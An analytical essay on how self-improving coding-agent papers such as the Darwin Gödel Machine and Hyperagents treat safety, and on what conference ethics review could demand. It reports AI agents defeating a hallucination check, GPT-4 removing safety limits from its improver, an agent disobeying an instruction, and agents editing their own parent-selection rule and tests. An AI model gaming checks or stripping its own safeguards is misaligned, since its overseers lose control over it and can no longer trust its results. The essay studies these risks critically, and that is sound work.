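| Risk passage | Impact statement, about 160 words | Safety discussion of about 370 words and an appendix of about 335 | None in the main text |
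| Safeguards named | Sandbox | Sandbox, restricted network, resource limits, held-out tests, public logs, human oversight | None in the main text |
| Risk measured in that passage | None | None | No passage |
| Earlier safety work cited | Darwin Gödel Machine, for the sandbox | Ecoffet and colleagues, and Sheth and colleagues, but not the STOP or Darwin Gödel Machine sections | None (earlier systems cited for method only) |

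*Group-Evolving Agents*, by an outside group, shows the clearest sign of influence from the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. It describes isolating its experiments "following" that paper, though isolation was the easiest precaution to copy. It also presents improvement "without any human intervention" as an advantage, and its impact statement doesn't mention oversight.

### Agents that pool their discoveries

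Each Darwin Gödel Machine agent learns only from its one parent, so a useful tool that appears in one branch can fail to reach the others. Weng and colleagues pick two parents at a time and give each the records of both: past code changes, an attempt at an unsolved task, the log of that attempt and its result. Their best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents.

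The impact statement raises sensible worries that the process could drift away from what people intend, use a lot of computing power, or produce "increasingly complex systems that are difficult to fully understand". The researchers had data on the last worry but did not connect the two. Their system added 9,663 lines of code in reaching its best score on SWE-bench Verified, and 8,677 lines in only four iterations on Polyglot, the multi-language coding benchmark. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need about 32 hours to read the SWE-bench changes once. A research team could do that, but STOP's improvers were only a few dozen lines long, and the STOP researchers had defended work on scaffolds partly because people can read them.

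Pooling also makes it harder to trace where a behavior came from. The best agent combined material from 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best agent in the comparison system. Zhang and colleagues had considered a traceable lineage one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's safeguards, but a lineage with 17 contributors is harder to audit than a single line of descent. An unwanted trick could also spread the same way as a useful one, since nothing in the agents' shared records marks which tricks are unwanted.

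Weng and colleagues inserted bugs into agents' scaffolds and counted how many iterations the agents took to repair them. Over five trials, the pooled agents averaged 1.4 iterations and the isolated agents averaged 5. The same experiment with a safety limit in place of a bug could have shown whether the agents would remove that too. That was a plausible outcome, since GPT-4 had repeatedly removed limits from STOP's improver in the name of simplification.

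### Hyperagents: editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the step in which another model proposed general improvements to them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this step a bottleneck. The step suits coding, where an agent that solves tasks better also edits itself better, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at editing code.

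Their answer is a "hyperagent", a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is one line telling it to modify "any part of the codebase". So the new design removed both a bottleneck and the request for general improvements. The researchers guarded against a different kind of cheating by keeping the final test tasks away from both agents.

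To find out whether the meta agent really learns to improve other agents, they froze it and measured what it could do in a new subject:

imp@k = s(A\*) − s(A)

Here A is the starting task agent, A\* is the best of up to k agents produced from it, chosen using separate validation tasks, and s is the score on held-out tasks. On grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, the original meta agent had a median imp@50 of zero. Hyperagents from earlier runs on paper reviewing and robot training reached 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

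This is more direct evidence of recursive improvement than earlier systems had produced, though it has two limitations. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. After 200 iterations of full self-improvement, runs with a head start reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The researchers write that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement and that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

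The important result for safety is that the skill of improving agents is now code that works in a subject it wasn't developed in. If a meta agent had learned to game scores, that might carry over too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues released the agents and their logs, but their safety text does not discuss what others might do with them.

### Whether the safety text grew with the system

In some ways, the paper describes its precautions more fully than most earlier papers do. The researchers specify "no general external network access", which is clearer than the accounts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's network access. They list limits on time, memory and computing, and they say that their public logs include failures. They also concede that hiding the test tasks "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy", and that safeguards like theirs may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as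 such systems grow more capable.

The treatment of cheating is weaker than before. In the appendix, the researchers warn that agents "may discover strategies" that exploit flaws in an evaluation, and cite a 1997 article on university audits. Zhang and Clune, two of the researchers, had already helped document a real case, in which a Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated a check on invented tool use, but the safety text does not mention it.

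The experiments produced plenty of data for a measurement. The main comparison on paper reviewing and robotics covered five methods, each with five runs of 100 iterations, or 2,500 chances to create an agent. If a search of the logs had found no attempt to reach the network or tamper with a score, the true rate would probably be below about 0.12% per iteration. The bound would be looser for related agents, but other teams could still compare their own results with it.

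The researchers also don't define "human oversight". They write that they maintained it "throughout all experiments", but don't describe who looked at what. A printed example of an agent's memory gives some idea of the pace. At 01:03:41, the agent recorded that its latest version was accepting 94% of the papers it reviewed. Just under three minutes later, it recorded a diagnosis and a new approach. A person could read the log afterwards, but it is hard to imagine one approving each step at that speed.

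Some agents also wrote their own monitoring code. One noticed that it was accepting 99% of papers with an accuracy of 49%, and corrected itself, raising its accuracy to 63%. The researchers call this ability crucial for any self-improving system. The monitoring code is useful, but it checks performance instead of conduct, and a later version of the agent could delete it because it is part of the editable program.

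### The boundary that moved

Almost everything in a hyperagent is editable, so the fixed parts matter most. The appendix lists them: the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of iterations and the rule that selects parents. The researchers write that these stay fixed "to ensure safety, prevent evaluation gaming, and keep runs comparable". In the main text, they say they fixed the selection rule to isolate the effect they wanted to study, and in the conclusion they add that keeping such parts fixed improves "experimental stability and safety". The safety discussion mentions predefined tasks and metrics, but not the selection rule.

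In one set of experiments, agents could edit the rule for choosing parents. The newest agent in the archive chose the parents for the next round, at first at random. Agents soon replaced random choice with standard search formulas, and a representative later version added a "recency bonus". This is a common way to keep a search moving, and nothing suggests a bad motive, but the bonus may also have favored the newest agent, which was making the choice. A fixed rule prevents this conflict of interest.

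The change didn't clearly improve performance, either. Average test scores were 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule people had written, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers could have used this to argue for keeping the rule fixed as a safety measure, since doing so didn't lower scores in their tests. Instead, they treat the result as a sign that the extension is feasible and call further steps in this direction promising.

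They also describe how the boundary could move next, with systems modifying the evaluation protocols, then their "execution environment", and eventually their hardware. The sandbox, the main safeguard in the safety discussion, is in the execution environment, so future versions might edit it, and the researchers do not explain what would replace it.

### A safety page that Meta probably did not write

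A detailed page on the documentation site Mintlify gives guidance on running Hyperagents. It reproduces the warning from the project's README and adds a list of risks, a description of the sandbox and some recommendations. The page is franker than the paper. For instance, it describes alignment guarantees as weakest over many generations of self-modification.

The page looks official, but an AI agent probably wrote most of it. Dens Sumesh, an engineer at Mintlify, explains that anyone can create such a site for a public code repository by changing the repository's web address, which prompts AI agents to read the code and write the pages. The researchers therefore shouldn't be credited with the page's candor or blamed for its errors.

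The page also differs from the paper on two safeguards. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe enforced memory and computing limits, but the page advises users to set these themselves. The paper rules out general network access, while the page gives network requests as an example of what the container may permit. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can impose limits on its own machines without building them into the code it releases. The container settings in the released code would show which protections a new user gets.

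The page includes an instruction to read each generation's changes and stop the run if one looks dangerous. This is stronger than anything in the safety discussion, and the paper's phrase about human oversight doesn't commit anyone to doing it. A companion page, Mintlify's *generate loop*, describes the editable selection rule as an option that is off by default and runs inside a container when turned on. If this is right, the developers took a sensible precaution that their safety discussion omits.

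### An agent that could edit its own test

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* followed the method of Hyperagents but not its safety section. One agent develops optimization software, and a "hyper agent" rewrites both agents' instructions. Yu and colleagues borrow the parent selection idea from the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and cite both.

Yu and colleagues also appear to have dropped the fixed evaluator. They list four kinds of file that the agents edit in the software project, including the procedure that tests it. They describe all the system's inputs as editable source code, and each new version gets its score when the project runs. On this description, an agent could raise its score by weakening the test. They may have protected the test files in practice, although the main text doesn't mention it. They report no tampering, and the changes they describe are ordinary design work,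 such as combining two search methods. Still, a short paragraph on risk might have prompted them to explain how they kept the test reliable.

### One warning, three systems

The most faithfully copied safety text is a warning in code releases. The Hyperagents warning quoted on Mintlify is identical to the one Zhang and colleagues published with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a coding system by a different group that appeared at ICLR 2026, builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and also retains the warning.

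Copying the warning is better than deleting it, and it reaches people about to run the software. But the warning includes a judgement that overtly malicious actions are highly unlikely "under our current settings and with the models we use". That wording comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, and Hyperagents let agents rewrite the procedure for changing themselves. The judgement may be true of all three, but identical wording is no evidence that anyone reassessed the risk.

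### How common are safety sections?

In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort a large literature by which part of the agent changes and where the signal for the change comes from. They also compare their survey with three earlier ones on eight features, including historical roots and evaluation. Safety is not one of the eight, although they promise to discuss safety considerations near the end. Neither the sorting nor the comparison shows how many papers discuss risk. Five of the twelve authors also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so the survey is partly a description of the field by people who work in it.

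That description helps explain why oversight gets so little space. Ren, Chen and colleagues describe the field's main goal as controllable evolution "with minimal or even no human input". They write that EURISKO, a self-modifying program from decades earlier, depended on its user to interpret results and remove unproductive rules. They treat this dependence as a limitation to overcome, but from a safety point of view, the user provided the oversight. Researchers who present removing people as progress have little reason to describe in detail what those people did.

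The three papers in the table can't show how common safety sections are. They all descend from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which makes its influence look larger than it would across the field. Even if they were a random sample, finding risk passages in two out of three would be compatible with a true share from about 9% to 99%. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would require checking about 100 randomly chosen papers.

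A count of safety passages would also need careful interpretation. Conferences often ask for impact statements, so authors may have included a passage because they had to, rather than because they chose to follow another paper's example. Authors who left one out may still have taken precautions, such as running generated code in a container, which is common practice and may not have seemed worth mentioning.

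## 2025 and 2026: what outside review could require of these papers

One argument against safety sections is that nobody outside a project could make its authors change anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good test of this because its paper was peer reviewed at ICLR, which publishes its rules. ICLR could have rejected the paper or made acceptance depend on revisions, so the argument is wrong about the conference paper. It is nearly right about the experiments and the code release, and the preprint had been public for months before anyone at ICLR reviewed the work.

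| When | Who outside the team could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiments | Funders, and the companies selling access to the models | Withhold money or access |
| Before the preprint, May 2025 | Websites that host papers and code | Refuse to host them under their general rules |
| Peer review, September 2025 to January 2026 | ICLR's reviewers, chairs and ethics board | Ask for changes, accept conditionally or reject |
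| After publication | Any reader | Comment, check the logs, repeat the experiments |

### Before the experiments

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards or IRBs in the United States, protect people who take part in studies, for instance by checking that they understand the risks and have agreed to them. Zhang and colleagues write in the conference version's ethics statement that the project involved no human subjects or personal information, and that "IRB approval was therefore not required". That is correct under the usual rules, but it doesn't mean that a board considered the experiment and found it safe.

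The AI Scientist shows how review rules can cover one part of a project and not another. Its researchers got approval from a university board before sending AI-written papers to human reviewers, because those reviewers were subjects in an experiment. A script that copies itself until someone intervenes raises no question of consent, so it falls outside a board's usual work. Universities do have committees for risks to more than a study's participants, such as the biosafety committees that review work on genetically modified organisms. Zhang and colleagues mention no equivalent for software that rewrites itself.

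Funders could have set safety conditions. The paper's acknowledgements list the Vector Institute, Canadian public research money, the philanthropy Schmidt Futures and a private donor, and three of the five authors list Sakana AI as an affiliation. According to the ethics statement, sponsors and employers did not influence the experimental design or the decision to publish. Researchers include such statements to show their independence, but if this one is accurate, nobody who paid for the work imposed a safety requirement on its design.

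The companies that supplied the models had the most direct power. Claude and OpenAI's models ran on their makers' servers, and the researchers say they followed the terms of service. Either company could have stopped the agents, which can't act without a model, by closing the account. But providers write their terms of service to prevent prohibited uses, and repairing bugs in open-source software is an ordinary use. There is no sign that either company examined the project.

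The EU's AI Act probably didn't apply either. Article 2 excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market. An agent working through benchmark tasks in a container fits that description. The act also exempts free and open-source systems, with exceptions such as high-risk uses, so the code release was probably outside it. The research exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and a company that put an evolved agent into a product could not rely on it.

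### Publication before review

The preprint appeared in May 2025. ICLR's paper deadline was 24 September, and the chairs were due to announce decisions on 22 January 2026, nearly eight months after the preprint. Posting a preprint before review is normal in machine learning. ICLR allows it and, in its reviewer guide, recommends that reviewers ignore any preprints they come across, which helps keep reviewing anonymous.

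It also limits what a rejection can do. ICLR could have kept the paper out of its program, but it couldn't have withdrawn a method that people had already read. The submission would also have stayed online, because ICLR publishes every submission, including those it rejects.

In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues write that their release "will include default sandboxing, guardrails, and clear documentation of intended use", although the paper's abstract already links to the open-source code. The README published with that code has no statement of intended uses. A reviewer who compared the ethics statement with the README could have asked for one, which would have taken an hour to add.

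### What ICLR could ask for

All ICLR authors must acknowledge its Code of Ethics, parts of which fit self-improving agents rather well. Under the code, researchers should carefully analyse the "emergent properties of systems" and must also report signs of risk that might result in harm. ICLR reserves the right to reject work at any point for violating the code. But the code is presented as a set of principles rather than as prescriptive, and it contains no rule about sandboxes, logs or agents that change their own software. ICLR planned to review the code annually at first, but the published text was last reviewed in August 2020.

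The ethics statement is a separate, weaker document. It is optional, can't be longer than a page, and is recommended by ICLR only to authors who think their paper raises ethical questions. ICLR has kept it optional for 2027. Zhang and colleagues did more than the rules required by writing a page, which counts in their favor.

Each reviewer also states in a short ethics report whether the paper might violate the code and, if so, why. If a reviewer says it might, the area chair (the person who manages a group of papers) works with the program chairs and an ethics board to resolve the matter. Reviewers don't have to allege a violation to ask for more evidence, because ICLR lets them request extra experiments of limited scope that test the existing results more thoroughly. A reviewer could have asked for a larger hallucination case study or a search of the logs.

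Reviewers would first have needed to find the case study. It is in an appendix, as is the claim that the work "was never unsafe", and ICLR doesn't require reviewers to read appendices. The ethics statement, which comes before the references, says that self-improvement was restricted to "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses". Taken literally, that would let agents edit the programs that scored them, which doesn't fit the method described in the rest of the paper. This is probably loose wording, but an ethics reviewer should check.

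ICLR's description of its 2023 process suggests what a flag would have led to. Five chairs sorted 190 flagged papers. A paper with a concern about its model or method went to the ethics committee only if there was deployment or immediate harm, and otherwise stayed with the program chairs. Zhang and colleagues had not deployed their agents, so under that rule their paper would probably not have reached the committee. At least 20 papers got detailed review in 2023, and ICLR accepted five on the condition that their authors first address the committee's concerns. It accepted the others after clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so it reports no rejection on ethical grounds alone.

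The 2026 process was also unusually disrupted. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews. Midway through the discussion between authors and reviewers, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of many authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, the chairs froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors replied, and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. If a reviewer had raised a score in return for a promised safety experiment, the reset would have undone the increase. The chairs' account of enforcing the Code of Ethics that year covers undisclosed use of language models and references to papers that don't exist.

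ICLR makes its reviews public, but the OpenReview page for the Darwin Gödel Machine paper was not accessible at the time of writing. It is therefore unclear whether a reviewer flagged the paper, raised safety or asked for changes. The conference version added no safety experiment, so if a reviewer asked for one, the paper was accepted without it.

ICLR's rules also let anyone with an OpenReview account comment on a submission, under their own name, during the public discussion, which was due to run from 11 November to 3 December. A safety researcher could have asked who exercised the "human oversight". The comment would not have been binding, but the people deciding on the paper would have found it harder to overlook than a blog post.

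### Impact statements since 2020

NeurIPS did much to establish the practice of writing about risk in machine-learning papers. In 2020 its chairs required every paper to discuss the work's broader impact, both positive and negative. The requirement was easy to satisfy. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that authors could write that their work had no foreseeable societal consequence.

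Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average was 169 words long, and about 10% of authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Statements used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, since a sentence can mention a benefit in order to doubt it. But Ashurst and colleagues identify an incentive that would produce this pattern, since authors gain nothing by describing harms in depth and may lose something. They also found thoughtful statements, and thought it was too early to judge the idea after a first year with little guidance and few examples.

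*Group-Evolving Agents* has an impact statement of about 160 words, almost exactly the 2020 average. The longest statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. A statement that long can be informative, but it didn't keep OpenAI from building much larger models.

NeurIPS replaced the required section with a checklist in 2021, because authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) reported that the conference adopted a formal code two years later. NeurIPS also ran an ethics review for flagged papers, but has rarely used it to reject papers or set conditions on them. In 2021, it accepted a small number of papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. The next year, NeurIPS (2022) confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions and considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or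 conditional acceptance. VentureBeat (2020) reported that reviewers had rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, but later research describes rejection for ethical reasons alone as impossible before 2021.

Many of the concerns in these reviews were whether people had consented to the use of their data, whether the data identified them, and whether it contained bias. Much of the research-practice part of the NeurIPS (2021) guidelines covers the same questions. Reviewers trained on these examples know what to ask about a dataset of face images, but they have much less guidance for reviewing an agent that removes a check on its own behavior.

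AI music research has a similar problem. Researchers in the field seldom write ethics statements and often fail to engage with the implications when they do, according to *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025).

Computer security conferences have gone further than ICLR in making rules. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) compares the 2026 rules of six of them, all of which can reject a paper for not complying. USENIX, for example, requires a titled ethics section, an analysis of who might be affected, a weighing of benefits and harms, and an account of mitigations. Mandatory sections tend to become generic and perfunctory, according to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). Security committees, like ICLR's, also decide only after the research is done.

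In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the chairs of NAACL 2021, a language technology conference, called ethics review highly valuable but very hard to do well at the conference stage. They wanted as much of it as possible to happen before submission.

### What happens after a flag

ICLR is the only one of the three largest machine-learning conferences that releases all its submissions and reviews, so researchers can measure the effect of an ethics flag there. According to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026), NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers and lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers.

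*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,893 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, when about one submission in 18 was flagged. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, so the other 641, about 26%, were presumably accepted. The acceptance rate for all submissions in 2026 was 27.4%. The comparison is rough because the flagged papers span five years, but it doesn't suggest that a flag greatly reduces a paper's chance of acceptance.

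The researchers then searched for later public versions of the rejected and withdrawn papers. They found matches for 446 and checked by hand whether the part a reviewer had objected to had changed.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

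In the 25 review histories the researchers read closely, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, and later versions left those concessions out. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. One author told the researchers that review was "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

The 83% figure for papers without a change in the research has limits. Some flags must have been mistaken, and those called for no change. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview. The sample also excludes accepted papers, though a conference has the most leverage over a paper it is about to accept. The study shows what reviewers typically achieve after a rejection,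 so it doesn't show what they could have achieved with the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which was about to be accepted.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before a full paper exists. Early review would suit self-improving agents because their runs are expensive to repeat. A reviewer who saw the Darwin Gödel Machine plan beforehand could have asked the researchers to record every blocked network request. If a reviewer asked for that record after the run, the researchers would have to search the existing logs or pay for another run.

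### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 the largest AI companies began letting some outsiders see their work much earlier. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

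A bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can impose a penalty. The two companies' announcements describe access and a right to publish, but no power to stop a training run or a release. By the strict test of external review, ICLR had more authority over the Darwin Gödel Machine paper than METR has over Anthropic, but METR has much better information. ICLR's reviewers had a few weeks to read a finished paper along with several others, while an evaluator inside a company can learn about a problem that no paper will mention.

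Neither arrangement was designed for a small academic team. Five researchers can't host resident examiners, and few evaluators would assign their limited staff to a bug-fixing agent when they could examine an unreleased frontier model. Sending a plan and a sample of logs to one outside reader would suit a team that size better.

### The cost of asking earlier

One can reasonably argue that nobody needed to intervene. The makers of the commercial models used in the Darwin Gödel Machine had tested them before release, and US and British government institutes had also tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers used. If the worst plausible outcome was a wasted computing budget, a review committee would mostly have added delay.

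Reviewing every paper would also take a lot of time. If two people spent two hours each on a plan for every paper submitted to ICLR in 2026, the reviews would take about 78,000 hours, or some 39 years of full-time work. Most of that time would go to papers with no conceivable hazard. Review could also delay the research, since a six-week wait would be three times as long as the two-week run it preceded. And a rule that binds only universities could push the work into companies, which don't have to publish anything.

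The argument from earlier testing has a gap, though, because testers examine a model with the scaffolds available at the time, and Zhang and colleagues set out to find better ones. A developer's test of the model is therefore weaker evidence about the evolved agent than about the initial agent, and this difference grows as the research succeeds.

The objection that review takes too much time is also much weaker against a narrow rule. At four hours per plan, reviewing 100 papers on agents that edit their own code would take 400 hours, about ten weeks of one person's time. Some useful requests would take even less time, such as asking Zhang and colleagues for the cheating rates they left out of the case study.

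## 2025 and 2026: the case against the research and its authors' defence

Some critics of self-improving agents go beyond asking for better experiments and want researchers to stop, or at least to solve the safety problems first. Both sides can cite the safety sections as evidence that researchers know the dangers. Defenders can point to the precautions described there, while critics can object that the researchers went ahead anyway.

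### Why a safety check goes out of date

In February 2025, three months before the Darwin Gödel Machine preprint, Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner and three colleagues made a technical case for caution in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. Four of the five worked at CISPA, a German research center for information security, and the fifth at Microsoft. They define an open-ended AI system as one that keeps producing things, such as programs, scientific findings or pictures, that are both novel and learnable for an observer.

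The definition has a precise form. Suppose an observer has seen everything the system produced up to time t and has formed a model of it, M_t. Let L(M_t, A) be the model's error when it predicts a new product A. The system is novel if, for any two times t < t′, there is a still later time t* such that

E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)]

where E stands for the expected value. An observer who stopped learning at time t will therefore always meet something later that is even harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for any t < t′ < t*,

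E[L(M_t, A_t*)] > E[L(M_t′, A_t*)]

which means that an observer who has watched for longer makes better predictions.

Sheth and colleagues infer from the novelty condition that open-ended AI is necessarily unpredictable, so nobody can vouch in advance for everything a run will produce. The inference is sound, but largely because the definition already contains the conclusion, and it applies equally to a harmless program that writes ever stranger poems. In practice, it means that a safety check goes out of date, because someone who examined the agents at round 10 knows less about them by round 80. The learnability condition is more encouraging, since an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what the agents will do. Together, the two conditions support continuous oversight over a single approval at the start.

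The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the definition only partly. Sheth and colleagues mean systems without an explicit objective, and they note that a clear reward helps people predict what an ordinary learning system will do. Zhang and colleagues scored their agents on a benchmark but also kept mediocre agents for variety. This design may combine two hazards, because agents can cheat on the benchmark and the varied search can find cheats that nobody thought of.

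Sheth and colleagues also warn that a system's goals can change during a run, and that parts which behave well separately can behave badly together. In their example, incentives force several agents without harmful goals to cause harm. They expect legal trouble too, since it is unclear whether developers are to blame for behavior they never designed. Their "impossible triangle" is the more doubtful claim that designers cannot have safety, speed and novelty all at once and must limit one. They illustrate it with a diagram and some plausible cases, such as slowing down for drug discovery, but they don't prove it. Some precautions, including running code in a container, reduce speed or novelty very little.

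### Which proposals the Darwin Gödel Machine followed

Zhang and colleagues cite this warning, and some of their precautions match its proposals. This doesn't show that the warning influenced them, because sandboxing was already standard advice and critics of The AI Scientist had demanded it the year before.

| Proposal by Sheth and colleagues | What Zhang and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the system from taking risky actions in the real world | Done, with containers, time limits and limited network access |
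| Make the system explain its decisions in ordinary language | Largely done, since a model wrote each proposed change as a readable bug report |
| Have a person watch new products and filter which ones the system builds on | Half done, with monitoring but no approval step |
| Set rules that the system must never break | Partly done, since agents could not edit the selection rule, but one agent disobeyed an explicit instruction |
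| Have a cheap monitor check everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one | None reported |
| Limit how complex the products may become | None reported |
| Try to make the whole system produce something unsafe | None reported, though a case study tested one known fault |

The layered monitor would have been the most useful addition. A model was already reading some of the records to propose improvements, so the researchers could have used a model to check for misconduct as well. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of a run's estimated 2,850 task records, a person would have had roughly 28 false alarms to read, an afternoon or two of work. A monitor would also miss some cases, but Zhang and colleagues reported no system for catching misconduct across all the records. The limit on complexity matters more for successors such as *Group-Evolving Agents*, whose system added thousands of lines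 of code.

### A harder title

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted a revised version of the paper for July 2026 under the title *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Sheth and colleagues had called safety "essential" in 2025, and they now argue that it must come before deployment. In the new abstract, they add a mention of self-evolving agents, insist on addressing the risks "preemptively", and doubt that existing safety frameworks are enough on their own.

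The new title is also narrower in that it concerns deployment. A university team that runs agents on benchmark tasks in a container deploys nothing, so Zhang and colleagues could accept the title without changing their experiment. Their code release is a harder case, because anyone can deploy released code. A summary from the institute of one co-author, Sahar Abdelnabi, is milder than the title. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), safety research must advance "alongside capabilities". That would let work on self-improving agents continue, whereas if safety research had to come first, someone would have to decide when it had gone far enough. The 2025 version called on policymakers to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems but did not define the threshold.

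Near the end of the 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues list three opposing views: that too much caution could hold the field back, that present systems may be too weak to do much harm, and that such systems may be so uncontrollable that safety measures are futile. They don't answer these one by one. A year later, the organizers of a workshop gave a version of the second view when critics asked why they said so little about safety.

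### The workshop in Rio de Janeiro

The workshop took place in April 2026 alongside ICLR, the conference that had accepted the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. It was the first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement, and its organizers expected more than 500 people. They wrote on its website (ICLR, 2026) that the subject was "no longer a speculative vision" and invited work that would make self-improvement "measurable, reliable, and deployable".

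David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told an interviewer beforehand that holding such a workshop was "completely wild and crazy" and "unconscionable". He said that researchers were treating the subject like an arcane mathematics problem, and that this showed how little the field cared about its effect on society. Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, replied by email. He agreed that the organizers could make the emphasis on safety clearer, since nobody wants a stronger AI to go out of control. But he thought the field was at an early stage, when the organizers wanted to encourage many ways of improving skills. Research on safety, he wrote, would be "very welcome and strongly self-motivated".

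The website supports part of Krueger's complaint. Alignment, security and safety together make up one of six "lenses" in the call for papers, and the two examples given are long-term stability and the risk that an update makes a system worse. An engineer would care about both in any product. The organizers also welcomed work on rollback (undoing a bad change), which is a real safety tool. None of the seven references on the page is mainly about safety, though one, the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, has a safety section. In one oral session, ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), the two talks were on memory designs for agents and on whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. The second could help people who want warning of such automation as much as people who want to achieve it. Two ten-minute talks cannot show how much of the program concerned safety, and a count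 of the accepted papers would be better evidence.

Krueger's charge that the field is unserious fits some of its members poorly. Jeff Clune, one of the workshop's eight listed speakers, has written about the risks for years. But he and another speaker, Yuandong Tian, also had a large stake in the subject. They were among the co-founders of Recursive Superintelligence, which announced about two weeks after the workshop that it had raised more than $650 million. The workshop page listed Tian under "Stealth Startup" and Clune under the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind.

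Zhuge's reply depends on how long the early stage will last. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article for the German magazine Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) reports Clune's forecast of a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. This implies a chance of about 5% in each of the first two years and, if it hasn't happened by then, about 18% in each of the next three. On this forecast, the early stage could end within a few years. Zitong Yang, whose dissertation at Stanford was on self-improving AI, is less sure, and told Schlak that people still choose which code an AI should improve and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

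In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) reported for Axios that by September Anthropic and OpenAI researchers were describing the training of new models as increasingly automated. An OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments. Zhuge's point still holds for the academic systems at the workshop, which are small. But safety research also takes the fewest resources at an early stage, which was the STOP researchers' best reason for studying failures in GPT-4.

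The claim that safety research is "self-motivated" is easier to check. If researchers in this field had strong reasons of their own to do it, at least one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's three successors would probably have measured a risk, but none reported doing so in its safety text.

### Clune's first reason: the benefits

Clune gives the fullest defence of the research in his 2026 essay. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question and takes the risks of superintelligence extremely seriously, but he offers three reasons for doing the work. Each depends on a further claim he doesn't argue for.

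He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cure diseases, end scarcity and provide almost free personal education. He concludes that the benefits "outweigh the risks" but puts no number on either. Suppose success is worth G, a catastrophe costs L, and the chance of catastrophe is p. Building the technology is better than never building it if

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as L/G < (1 − p)/p

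An opinion piece in Common Dreams asks how any benefit could justify the one-in-six chance of doom that it attributes to the average researcher. In expected-value terms, going ahead at that risk makes sense only if a catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as success would be good. At a 1% risk, the limit is 99 times. People who think losing humanity's whole future is incomparably bad will reject the bet at either risk, unless they count an equally long and much better future as a benefit of success. An average can also be well above most researchers' estimates if a minority gives very high ones.

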